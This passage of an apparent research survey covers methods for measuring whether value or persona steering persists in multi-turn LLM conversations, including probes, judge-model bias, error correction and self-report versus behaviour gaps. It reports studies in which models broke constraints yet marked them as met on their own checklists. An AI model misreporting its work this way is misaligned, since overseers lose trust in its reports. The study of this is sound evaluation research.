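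Liscio and colleagues don't say which side ought to prevail, so their scores measure which side had more influence, and a lower score isn't necessarily a failure. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) includes a test closer to this problem. The test first establishes a persona's commitments, then adds ambiguous or temporary hints, and finally applies pressure such as urgency or emotional appeals. The model has to keep the commitments that still hold, revise others when there is good reason, and ask when the evidence is unclear.

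### How far the conclusions reach

The most serious weakness is the probe. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a text expressing a value higher than one that doesn't, was between 0.73 and 0.85 for the four values; chance would give 0.5. On texts with graded labels, its scores correlated with the labels at about 0.76 for security but only 0.24 to 0.30 for power. The results for universalism against power therefore depend partly on a weak measure.

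Liscio and colleagues didn't check the probe against human judgements of their conversations, and their printed examples suggest that it needs checking. Llama-3.1-70B, steered toward self-direction, proposed a part-time role as a way to test independence "while still having a safety net". Many readers would call that a compromise, but it scored 1.38. If people would place a balanced reply somewhere other than zero on the probe's scale, the count of 39 wins out of 48 could change.

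The meaning of the score may also shift during a conversation, because the researchers trained the probe on separate texts. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a model's activations that separated true answers from false ones. After a role-played conversation about consciousness or chakras, the direction still worked for general science questions, but it was reversed for questions on the topic of the conversation. A probe for values could fail in the same way on the subject the user keeps discussing.

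Subtracting a baseline helps only if the probe shifts equally in both runs, and steering may prevent that. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, found that values a model expresses by default and values it expresses because of a prompt correspond to only partly overlapping directions in its activations. The probe could therefore be more sensitive to one kind of expression than the other. Having people rate a few hundred of these replies would show whether the fall from 2.10 is visible in the text.

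Using only Gemma to play the user is a smaller problem for comparisons within the study, since every condition used it. But the user wasn't always neutral when it was supposed to be. In one unsteered conversation it wrote that it was "essentially trading financial security for mental sanity", and the target's reply scored 1.38 toward self-direction. Some of what looks like the target's own bias or drift may have come from Gemma. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) repeated its comparisons of assistants and personas with three models playing the users. Several differences appeared with all three, but the results of one task depended on which model played the user, and the conflict results might too.

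If a model's default value decides whether the user or the steering prevails, results in English may not hold in other languages, because defaults can differ between languages. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, gave models the same dilemmas in six languages and measured their support for 12 Chinese social values, such as harmony and the rule of law. Mistral-7B's average score was 63.6 in Chinese and 91.4 in Russian. Activation steering raised it by 19.9 points in Chinese but only 1.8 in Russian, perhaps because the Russian score had little room to rise. The same steering could therefore override a user's values in one language but not in another, although the Qwen models were more consistent across languages.

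Ten turns were enough to show Qwen3-14B's early fall but were less adequate for the two Llama models. Llama-3.1-70B declined steadily over the whole conversation and might have continued to decline. Llama-3.1-8B, when prompted toward power, crossed to the opposite value only at about turn 7, so the prompt would have appeared to work if those conversations had stopped after five turns.

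## Scoring each reply with a language-model judge

The probe in the last experiment needs access to a model's activations, and researchers have to train a new one for every target model. A turn-level judge needs only text, so it works with closed models, and its instructions can describe any value profile. But it makes mistakes, and a change in those mistakes between the first turn and the tenth can look like fading.

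### What the judge reads

A judge needs at least one reply and one rule. In *SEQUOR*, the judge sees only the assistant's reply and a rule such as "Don't use any pronouns". It may reason first but must end with yes or no. If several rules apply, the judge checks each one separately, and the turn passes only if the reply obeys them all.

To score a reply against a value profile, the judge usually needs to see the user's message too. In the family example, "Yes, do it before Friday" could mean accepting the job or talking to the parents, and the judge can't tell which from the reply alone.

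Some criteria also depend on earlier turns. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models remember details such as a user's cat when they recommend house plants dozens of turns later. Its judges read the full history along with the reply. Each call gave the judge one yes-or-no criterion, with a note on borderline cases, so that a good impression on one point couldn't raise the score on another. However, reading the full history can shift the judge's standard, as the contrast effect in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* showed. In the family example, the judge would often need only a short list of facts, such as the father's illness and the Friday deadline.

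A judge can also read a segment of several turns or the whole transcript. This suits qualities that no single reply shows, such as whether the advice contradicts itself, but it makes it harder to tell when a change happened. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had judges score simulated medical consultations after two, four, six and eight messages, with each score covering everything the clinician had written so far. If a steered model followed a profile perfectly for five turns and then ignored it for five, a cumulative score would still be around 0.5 at turn 10, while a turn-level judge would give 0.

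It is better to have the judge score every run, including the unsteered baseline, with the same rubric written from the value profile, and not to tell it which replies came from a steered model. The judge doesn't need the original steering text. A system prompt may include instructions about tone or format unrelated to the values, and activation steering has no text.

### A rubric for the family shop

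Here is a specimen:

> Someone has asked an assistant for help. For this person, duty to parents comes before personal independence. Read their message and the assistant's reply, and judge how well the reply fits that priority, not whether the advice is wise or well written. First, if no reasonable answer to the message could favour one value over the other, write "not relevant" and stop. Give a 2 if the reply starts from the duty to the parents and treats a departure from it as needing a reason. Give a 1 if it gives both values similar weight, or mentions the parents only in passing. Give a 0 if it puts the person's own wishes first, or leaves the parents out. Don't raise the score just because the reply uses words like "duty" or "family". A one-line reply can score 2. Quote the words that decided the score, then give the score.

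"Dad, I won't go until we've found someone for the shop" scores 2, and a neutral list of pros and cons scores 1. Halving the scores puts them on the 0-to-1 scale.

A three-point scale can record a partial slip that a pass-or-fail verdict would miss or exaggerate. A pass-or-fail verdict is easier to check and correct, because the judge can make only two kinds of error. Testers can get some of both benefits by scoring on the scale and counting only the top score, 2, as a pass.

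The judge can also score each reply against a checklist. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MTalk-Bench*, scored spoken replies on seven to nine yes-or-no criteria and averaged the results. But an average can hide a failure on the most important criterion. A reply that mentions the parents, suggests someone to cover the shop and then advises leaving regardless could meet two criteria out of three. Ye and colleagues dealt with this by making some criteria mandatory, so a reply that fails any of them scores zero.

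It also helps to score competing values separately. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Inception*, steered models toward a new style partway through dialogues of 8, 16 and 24 turns. Their main measure was the score for the new style minus the score for the old one, and they scored quality separately. If a judge starts giving higher scores for everything, the increase cancels out in the difference. In the family example, the judge would give one score for duty to parents and another for independence. The results should report both scores, since a difference of zero could mean that the reply expresses both values or neither.

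A more detailed rubric isn't always better. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared eight judge configurations with expert judgements. Adding a rubric raised average agreement from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports, but lowered it on medical reviews and on the content of scientific surveys. Giving the judges a reference answer helped more on average than giving them a rubric, and combining the two was slightly worse than using the reference alone. A tester should therefore try the rubric on replies with known scores before using it on thousands of others.

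### When the value isn't relevant

The profile can't influence the replies to some messages. For example, if the user asks what time zone the new city is in, the answer can't reflect a preference for duty over independence.

Suppose there are 100 conversations and the steering doesn't fade, so 90% of relevant replies pass at every turn. All the first messages are relevant to the profile, but only 60 of the tenth messages are.

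| How the irrelevant replies count | Pass rate at turn 1 | Pass rate at turn 10 |
|---|---|---|
| As passes | 90% | 94% |
| As failures | 90% | 54% |
| Left out | 90% | 90% |

Leaving out replies where the value isn't relevant gives the right answer, provided the report also states how many replies remain at each turn. The judge must decide relevance from the user's message alone. If it were given the reply first, it might mark an acceptance letter that ignores the parents as not relevant because the letter isn't about them. It is safest to decide relevance in a separate call that includes only the message.

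*SEQUOR* dealt with relevance mostly before the test, by having three judge models compare each candidate rule with 100 random tasks. A rule stayed in only if every judge found it applicable to at least 70 of them. Some rules will still be paired with tasks they don't apply to, and the final judge has no "not relevant" option.

Two further filters made its rules easier to judge. The researchers kept a rule only if every judge found that at least 70% of replies broke it when nobody had asked for it. They also dropped rules, such as "Write a creative response", if the three judges agreed on fewer than 70% of replies. Many value profiles might fail one of these tests because, for example, a model may already give family duty some weight without steering, and judges may disagree about how much weight a reply gives it.

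### Testing a judge on replies with known answers

To choose a judge, the *SEQUOR* researchers paired 500 rules with 500 tasks. For each pair, they asked both Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 to write one reply that obeyed the rule and one that broke it. The researchers read a sample to check that the replies obeyed or broke the rules as intended. Four candidate judges then scored all the replies.

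| Judge | Passed replies written to obey | Passed replies written to break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 84.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 87.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 88.3% | 0.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.1% | 1.3% |

All four judges were strict. They failed about one in ten replies that kept to the user's values and passed almost none that violated them. GLM-4.7 had the best overall accuracy, but the researchers chose GPT-oss-120B because it was nearly as accurate and more efficient.

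Some of the replies written to obey a rule may have broken it. If so, the judge was right to fail them, and its true pass rate on obeying replies is higher than 88.3%. The 0.7% error rate is probably lower than it would be in a persistence test, because a model told to break a rule will usually break it plainly, while a steered model that is drifting may break it only in part. All the replies also came from single-turn requests, so the test doesn't show whether the judge is equally accurate on replies from turn 50.

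### From judge errors to a distorted curve

Let p be the true share of replies that obey the rule. GPT-oss-120B passes 88.3% of those and 0.7% of the rest, so:

- Observed pass rate = 0.883p + 0.007(1 − p) = 0.007 + 0.876p

If true adherence falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the observed rate falls from 0.795 to 0.533. The observed rate is too low throughout, and the 30-point fall appears as a 26-point fall.

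The number 0.876 is the judge's pass rate on obeying replies minus its pass rate on breaking ones, a difference called Youden's index, or J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes both kinds of reply at the same rate. The measured change is the true change multiplied by J. A more lenient judge that passes 90% of obeying replies and 30% of breaking ones has a J of 0.60, so the same true fall would appear as a drop from 0.84 to 0.66, or only 18 points.

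Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

- Corrected adherence = (observed pass rate − 0.007) / 0.876

This turns 0.795 and 0.533 back into 0.90 and 0.60. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). It dates from 1978 and also applies to imperfect screening tests in medicine. They add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and the test scores.

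The added uncertainty can be large. Suppose a tester scores 200 replies at one turn and estimates the judge's error rates from 100 replies that keep to the user's values and 100 that break them. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a corrected adherence of 0.90 then has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Half of the variance comes from estimating the error rates, and scoring more conversations wouldn't reduce that part.

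Persistence is a ratio, so it doesn't need this correction if the judge's error rates are constant. The judge adds the same 0.007 to steered and unsteered scores and shrinks the gap between them by the same factor at every turn. In the invented example from the first section, the steering effect fell from 0.62 to 0.30. With GPT-oss-120B as the judge, the measured effect would fall from 0.54 to 0.26, and persistence would still be 48%.

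The more serious problem is a judge whose error rates change during the conversation. In the three cases below, the correction always uses the error rates from turn 1.

| What happens by turn 10 | True adherence | Observed pass rate | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering fades, judge stays the same | 0.90 → 0.60 | 0.795 → 0.533 | 0.90 → 0.60 |
| Steering holds, judge passes only 80% of obeying replies | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.795 → 0.721 | 0.90 → 0.81 |
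| Steering fades, judge passes 10% of breaking replies | 0.90 → 0.60 | 0.795 → 0.570 | 0.90 → 0.64 |

In the second case, the measured rate falls by more than 7 points although the target model hasn't changed, and the correction makes the fall larger. Comparing against an unsteered baseline removes only part of this error. If the baseline's true adherence were 0.30 throughout, its observed rate would fall by only 2.5 points, because the judge has become stricter only on replies that obey, and the baseline has fewer of them. The tester would wrongly conclude that the steering effect had shrunk by about 10%.

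In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied the same problem in comparisons between two models. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. The same error can occur when comparing early and late turns, because the correction assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether a reply obeys.

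### Earlier verdicts in the same context

A judge's error rate can change when it sees its own earlier verdicts, as it does when it scores a whole conversation in one running exchange. Scoring this way takes less compute than starting again for each reply, because the judge doesn't have to process the rubric every time.

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, measured how this saving affects the judgments. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use or a meal was healthy. They judged each item once with no history and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The answers in each history were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or balanced between the two.

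The average shift was about 5 percentage points. The most common verdict changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. The shift was 13.5 points for items on which a model had been very uncertain without any history, and 4.1 points for items on which it had always given the same answer. Models are often uncertain in judgements about values.

Five earlier answers had about the same effect as fifty. In a persistence test, this sort of bias would therefore appear within the first few turns and then level off. It would look like steering that fails early, and a tester who checked the judge only for gradual decline would miss it. The effect may start even sooner, because Temkit tested no histories shorter than five answers. It also may not always level off by five answers. In a closer look at two models, the probability of a "yes" from Llama 3.2 3B kept changing between 5 and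 50 earlier answers.

It is less clear which way earlier verdicts shift later ones. Temkit describes a move toward "no", strongest after mostly negative histories. But the paper's formula gives a positive score when a model moves toward the history's most common answer, and the score for mostly negative histories is −0.113, so by that formula those models moved toward "yes". In the two-model experiment, the probability of "yes" also rose after both positive and negative histories.

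The earlier verdicts seem to matter more than the amount of text. When Temkit replaced 50 balanced judgements with 50 factual questions and answers, the shift on code items fell from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B.

Temkit also had three models judge 21 items in a row, with each model's earlier answers kept as history. When the items were sorted from clearly good to clearly bad, the share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% to 100% by the fourteenth position. Temkit attributes the rise to accumulated bias, but an unbiased judge would show much the same rise because the items were getting worse. When good and bad items were interleaved, there was no significant trend, although the overall shift from the verdicts given without history was larger than with sorted items. Mixing the order can therefore stop the bias from correlating with the turn number, but it doesn't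 remove it.

### Replacing the judge

Changing the judge can also change the scores when the replies stay the same. Based on the rates in the *SEQUOR* table, if 90% of replies truly adhered, Qwen3-235B Instruct would pass 76.6% of replies and GLM-4.7 would pass 82.1%. A tester who scored early turns with one and late turns with the other would see a 5.5-point change caused entirely by the switch of judge.

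A provider can update a model without changing its name. Temkit couldn't match the names of two Anthropic models to dated versions, so anyone repeating the study later might be using different models.

A newer judge may be no more accurate than an older one. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges on four sets of examples with known answers, mostly choices between two responses. On one set, the smallest Qwen3 model was 46% accurate and the next size up was 62% accurate. But across four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, accuracy on the paired choices never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next. No judge was best on all four sets, so a tester can't assume that a judge with a good general record will be good at scoring a particular value.

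Using several judges makes the scores depend less on any one of them. Ye and colleagues averaged the verdicts of GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. Any two of these agreed on 94.1% of verdicts on average, but Qwen 3.6 was 3 to 4 points more lenient, and the scores for one target model differed by 8.7 points depending on the judge. All three judges produced almost the same ranking of the target models. The choice of judge therefore affects the level of a persistence curve more than it affects which of two steering methods scores higher.

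Asking the same judge several times helps much less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. On one set, Yang and colleagues estimated that the correlation between errors in a model's repeated verdicts was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Five votes carry about as much information as one independent vote at a correlation of 0.95, and as 1.3 independent votes at 0.70. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, so three judges shouldn't count as three independent measurements.

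### Longer replies

In a conversation about a decision, the first reply may be 400 words of advice and the tenth may be a three-line text message. If the judge gives longer replies higher scores, the scores will fall between the two even if both keep to the user's values equally well.

Yang and colleagues tested for this preference by adding generic, harmless padding to responses. Their measure of bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges, so better judges were less biased but still affected. Ansari and colleagues found a large association between length and rank in medical answers. When judges ranked eight answers to the same question, an answer twice as long placed 1.31 positions higher on average. In the simulated consultations, the difference was between 1.66 and 3.00 positions. But longer medical answers may actually be better, and physicians haven't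 finished rating the answers.

Length could also make a judge less accurate without making it more generous. Chen and colleagues tested four judges on six collections of documents averaging about 9,250 tokens, much longer than most chat replies. They divided each collection into quarters by document length. The judges' agreement with the experts generally fell as documents got longer in three collections and peaked in the second quarter in another. It showed no general decline for creative writing or medical reviews. So the effect of length depends on what the judge has to assess.

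In one of their examples, an answer of about 12,000 tokens gave extensive background on a chemistry simulation but addressed the user's actual problem in only a few sentences. The judge gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A judge might similarly overrate a long reply to the user with the family shop that discusses duty, sacrifice and gratitude at length before recommending the move.

Testers should plot both reply length and adherence by turn. They can also add one or two neutral sentences to a sample of late replies and score them again. If the scores rise, length accounts for some of the decline in adherence scores.

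### A judge's preference for its own family

Judges may also favour text that resembles their own. Ansari and colleagues had eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions from physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, to separate bias from quality.

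Every model favoured its own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average was 1.26 in a smaller test without a rubric, and telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias slightly. This suggests that the judges respond more to style or ways of reasoning than to a name. The preference was similar, at 1.27 positions, when the researchers counted both models from a family together.

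Ye and colleagues found almost no such bias. After adjusting for each judge's leniency and each target model's quality, they estimated that judges gave models from their own family an extra 0.4 points out of 100, which could easily be chance. Their judges answered narrow questions with a fixed correct answer, such as whether a reply used the latest price. Ranking eight medical answers by overall judgement leaves much more room for taste. Scoring with a rubric for a value profile falls somewhere between the two, so we can't tell from either result how large the bias would be.

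A constant preference would leave net drift roughly unchanged. In the consultations, the preference was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions after two, four, six and eight messages, with no clear trend. This is somewhat reassuring, but those models weren't steered. As steering fades and replies return to the model's usual style, a judge from the same family might increasingly favor them, which would hide part of the decline. Using a judge from a different family than the target model avoids most of this risk. *SEQUOR* doesn't fully avoid it, because GPT-oss-120B was both the judge and one of the models tested.

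### Safeguards

The simplest way to keep earlier verdicts from influencing a judge is to start a fresh context for each verdict. For 50 ten-turn conversations, each run with and without steering, this means 1,000 separate calls per judge. If that is too expensive, testers can use fresh contexts only for the replies the judge is least certain about, as Temkit suggests.

Testers should also shuffle all the replies before scoring, mixing early turns with late ones and steered runs with unsteered ones. Then, if the judge or its software changes during scoring, the change affects every turn about equally.

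The judge shouldn't see turn numbers, file names or anything else that reveals a reply's position in the conversation. Some clues will remain in the text, such as "as I said earlier" or a mention of the father's illness. A tester can check whether position affects the score by submitting the same reply twice, labelled once as turn 1 and once as turn 10. Any consistent difference in score must come from the label.

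An open-weight judge that the researchers run themselves is the easiest to keep unchanged, along with its prompt, settings and the program that extracts its verdicts. With a commercial judge, they can score the same 100 or so replies at the beginning and end of the work and compare the results. They should also save the judge's full answers. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues where judges debated their verdicts, the software treated an unreadable answer in the first round as a vote for the first response. The saved records didn't show how often this had happened, so it was unclear how much of the apparent improvement came from the debate. In a persistence test, researchers should count unreadable verdicts as missing and report how many there were for each turn.

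None of these steps shows that the judge is equally accurate throughout a conversation, so testers need to check early and late turns separately. They could follow *SEQUOR*'s method but write the obeying and breaking replies for real messages from turns 1 and 10, and include some that only partly break the profile. The check needs about 300 obeying replies for each of the two turns to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 88.3% to 80% in the judge's pass rate on those replies.

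Fiedler recommends reporting J for each group, and the difference between the two values with a confidence interval. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the judge is stable, because a small sample gives a wide interval. If the error rates differ, each turn needs its own correction. In the earlier example, where the judge's pass rate on obeying replies had fallen to 80%, using that rate for turn 10 gives (0.721 − 0.007) / (0.80 − 0.007) = 0.90, which removes the false decline.

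## Self-reports, internal readings and observed behaviour

Instead of relying on a judge, testers can question the target model, read its activations, compare texts by their embeddings or have a program check a fixed rule. Most of these methods are cheaper than judging every reply, but some can give the same results even when the model's advice changes.

| Instrument | What it detects | What it misses | Does it disturb the conversation? |
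|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Whether the model can still describe the steering | Whether its replies follow the steering | Yes, unless the tester asks in a copy and discards it |
| Activation reading | Movement along a direction fitted in advance | Changes in what that direction means | No |
| Embedding distance | How far a text is from a reference text | Whether the difference matters | Only if it needs extra questions |
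| Program check | Breaches of a rule that fits into code | Anything that needs interpretation | No |

### Steady self-reports and fading behaviour

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) assessed the same conversations with a questionnaire and outside observers. They told seven models to play an adult with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, such as losing focus and interrupting people. A fourth condition had no persona and can serve as an unsteered baseline. Each model described a typical workday, then talked to a simulated partner who asked simple, open questions and offered no opinions. The experiment included 1,370 conversations of 18 turns.

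At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model answered a 12-item ADHD questionnaire about itself, scored from 0 to 36. Three language models that had not seen the persona rated the conversation so far on the observer version of the same questionnaire.

| Persona | Self-report at turns 6, 12 and 18 | Observer rating at turns 6, 12 and 18 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2, 28.4, 28.4 | 17.5, 15.3, 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8, 17.1, 16.8 | 13.2, 11.7, 10.8 |
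| Low | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| None | 14.9, 15.2, 15.3 | 1.4, 1.5, 1.8 |

Observer ratings of the high persona fell by 3.5 points, while self-reports barely changed. After subtracting the baseline, 76% of the high persona's effect on observer ratings at turn 6 remained at turn 18, compared with almost all of its effect on self-reports.

The questionnaire also distinguished poorly between a moderate persona and no persona. At turn 6, the self-reports for these two conditions differed by only about two points, although the observers' ratings differed by almost 12.

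The test may miss some of the decline because the first measurement came at turn 6. In a separate experiment, where the models only wrote the workday description, the high persona averaged 20.0, which suggests that some of the decline came early.

Each of the observers' ratings also covered the whole conversation up to that point, so strong early replies kept later ratings up. If each rating were a simple average over those turns, the last six turns alone would score 11.4, which is 6.1 points below the 17.5 for the first six.

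The models differed widely. These are the changes in observer ratings of the high persona from turn 6 to turn 18:

| Model | Change |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | −5.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −4.8 |
| GPT OSS 120B | −4.4 |
| Grok 4.1 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −1.3 |

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues describe Claude as the most stable, but Gemini declined slightly less in their figures. No model's self-report for this persona changed by more than a point. GPT 5.1, Claude and Gemini also served as the observers. These three include both the least and the most stable models, so a preference for their own text can't easily explain the differences between models.

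The researchers acknowledge that the decline may have other causes. The conversation may have moved to topics that gave the model fewer chances to show symptoms, the passive partner may have given it little reason to elaborate, or the observers may have treated longer texts differently. The unsteered baseline can't rule these out, because its ratings were already too close to zero to fall much.

### Models that restate a rule and break it

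The same gap appears with explicit rules. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had seven models write research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints. In the main condition, the user pressed for changes over six turns with requests such as "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, a branch probe asked the model to restate the brief.

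The models' last restatements of the constraints were 97.3% accurate on average, and most errors came from answers cut off by a length limit. Kruthof also counted how often a model restated the constraints correctly but stretched or broke at least one in its final proposal. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, this happened in 7.9% of GPT-5.4's conversations and 93.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the rates ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%.

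These rates make the problem look worse than it was, because Opus scored 91% of its cases as constraints stretched rather than broken. Models also stretched some constraints when they wrote the proposal in one reply, so not every case is drift. But people who labelled 109 of the proposals found outright violations in 7.7% of those written in one reply and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

The brief stayed in the model's context throughout, so an accurate restatement shows only that the model could still find and copy the constraints. That still rules out forgetting as the cause of the violations.

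Asking the models to check their own work didn't help either. They were told to end each proposal with a checklist of constraints. For five of the models, a judge found 282 cases where a proposal departed from a constraint. The models listed the constraint in 229 of those cases, marked it as met in 223, and never marked it as broken.

### Why the two can part

One interpretation of the ADHD results is that the model can report symptoms more easily in a questionnaire than it can show them in conversation. An item about losing focus names the symptom, and the model can take its answer from the persona description, which is still in the context. If a conversation partner asks "What did you do after lunch?", the model has to introduce the symptom itself. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also point out that the model has direct access to the persona description when it reports on itself, while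 observers have to infer the persona from behaviour.

The questionnaire might only prompt the model to look up the answer, without affecting what it writes next. Or it might renew the instruction's effect, so that the next few ordinary replies also fit the persona better.

Kruthof's results suggest that the effect of going back over the brief depends on the model. In another condition, the models had to do this within the main conversation after turns 2 and 4. The share of conversations in which the model gave a correct restatement but departed from the constraints fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama-3.3-70B.

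*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a questionnaire affects later behaviour. Eleven models answered questions about how they would act in a particular task, such as a card game involving risk, and then did the task. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between answers and behaviour averaged 0.40 across three tasks, similar to the figure for people. When they were in separate conversations, the correlation fell sharply for sycophancy (the tendency to go along with others' opinions) but persisted for honesty.

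In one study, models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it, so a questionnaire left in the conversation can create some of the consistency it is supposed to measure. Assigning personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations but didn't make behaviour match those reports.

To test this explanation for the ADHD results, a researcher could copy each conversation at turns 6, 12 and 18 and continue the copies in different ways:

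- Ask the ADHD questionnaire, then the partner's next ordinary question.
- Ask an unrelated questionnaire of the same length, then the same ordinary question.
- Ask only the ordinary question.
- Delete the persona description, then ask the ADHD questionnaire.

A judge would score only the replies to the ordinary question. If those replies showed more of the persona after the ADHD questionnaire than after the unrelated one, the questionnaire would have renewed the instruction's effect. If the replies did not differ, and self-reports dropped to the unsteered level once the description was gone, the model had probably been taking its self-reports from the description.

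### Reading activations

Asking the question in a copy of the conversation protects the later turns, but the question can still change the state it is meant to measure. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, found directions in the activations of eight models for four states, such as being happy or sad and being focused or distracted. They held 100 ten-turn conversations with each model. At every turn, they asked the model in a copy to rate its state from 0 to 9, and read the activations before and after the question.

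The question moved the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far. The ratings had little connection with the reading before the question. In the cases with a clear link, that reading explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings on average, and the reading after the question explained 13.6%.

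Over the ten turns, the internal readings for happiness, interest and focus fell while the models' own ratings of these states rose, so a tester who relied on the ratings would have reported the opposite trend. The models had at most 27 billion parameters and were tested on these states rather than on values, so the size of the effect could be quite different for a value profile in a current model.

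A reading taken while the model writes its ordinary reply, as with Liscio and colleagues' probe, does not require asking the model a question. But the reading may depend more on the topic than on the steering. In *The Assistant Axis*, the user's latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the next reply's activations were to the default assistant persona. News of the father's illness could similarly shift a reading for family duty, even if the steering was still fully effective.

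Lampinen and colleagues saw the same reversal for ethical and unethical answers as for true and false ones, after the user declared an "opposite day" and the conversation included two examples of reversed answers. They also found that steering along the same direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation, so steering at a constant strength may not have a constant effect on the replies.

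It is misleading to check activation steering by measuring activations along the same direction the tester added. Part of that measurement comes from the addition and would stay high even if the text no longer expressed the value.

A tester can also use the probabilities the model assigns to possible replies. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) does this with prepared replies that express different personality traits or values in realistic situations. In the family example, the tester could stop after the user's tenth message and compare the probabilities of two texts of similar length, one promising to stay until someone can cover the shop and one announcing the move. The comparison doesn't require the model to describe itself and adds nothing to the conversation. But the tester needs access to the probabilities, and the model might never write either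 text on its own.

### Comparing texts and checking rules

*SPASM* measures drift in a persona's answers with embeddings:

- Drift at turn t = 1 − cosine similarity between the answer given before the conversation and the answer at turn t

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and drift is 1 minus the similarity, so a similarity of 0.90 gives a drift of 0.10. Both embedded texts are the persona's answers about itself, so this measure shares the questionnaire's main weakness, which is its reliance on self-reports. Applying the measure to ordinary replies would avoid that problem, but the measured drift would then also grow whenever the subject changed.

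Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *EVAL4SIM*, instead look for traces of the persona in the conversation. Software uses a persona description as a search query and ranks conversations by how well they match it. The higher the persona's own conversation ranks, the more clearly the persona shows. For real conversations between people, the search was almost perfect when there were only a few alternatives but much less accurate when there were 1,000.

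Bao and colleagues treat the human result as the target, so a simulated speaker loses points if its persona is too hard or too easy to find. Overly easy personas are penalised because people rarely announce their traits with phrases such as "As a teacher, I...".

They scored whole conversations, but a persistence test could run the search separately on early and late replies. The test users would need to have the same shop, job offer and parents, and to differ only in their values. Otherwise the search might find the right conversation just from the word "shop".

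Program checks apply the same standard at turn 1 and turn 50 and don't favour any model's style, but they can't check every constraint. Kruthof wrote every constraint so that a reader could check it from the proposal, yet programs could check only 104 of the 234. For most value profiles, the share would probably be much smaller.

Simple counts can also be misleading. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) counted phrases typical of refusals as a possible sign of caution. Models that people rated as more cautious tended to use fewer of these phrases (a correlation of −0.42), so Contreras discarded the measure. Counting mentions of the parents could fail in a similar way, because a reply may mention them five times while explaining why the user should leave anyway.

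### Stated values and actual advice

Even without steering or a long conversation, self-reports are a poor guide to behaviour. Contreras gave 25 models 300 questionnaire items, 30 times each, and had people rate a sample of the models' ordinary replies. The self-reports were highly consistent, but their correlation with the human ratings averaged 0.09 across five traits. The human ratings agreed much better with judge models' ratings, at 0.51.

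On one trait, responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the automated judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference was barely significant, but it is a reason not to treat agreement between a questionnaire and a judge as proof that both are right.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had ten models fill in a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values, then choose between actions in 3,000 situations based on Reddit posts asking for advice. Each action expressed a different value. The correlation between stated values and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people. Each correlation is based on only ten values, so the difference is weak evidence that people are more consistent than models. The result for people does suggest that a gap between stated values and choices isn't peculiar to language models.

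In a second experiment, four models picked the action that best fitted a given value 88.7% of the time. They did worse when told to answer as a person who strongly held that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, at 3.9 percentage points on average and 6.6 for the value of achievement. These drops are small and come from single questions, so they don't show how much a model's behaviour would differ from its understanding of a value over a long conversation.

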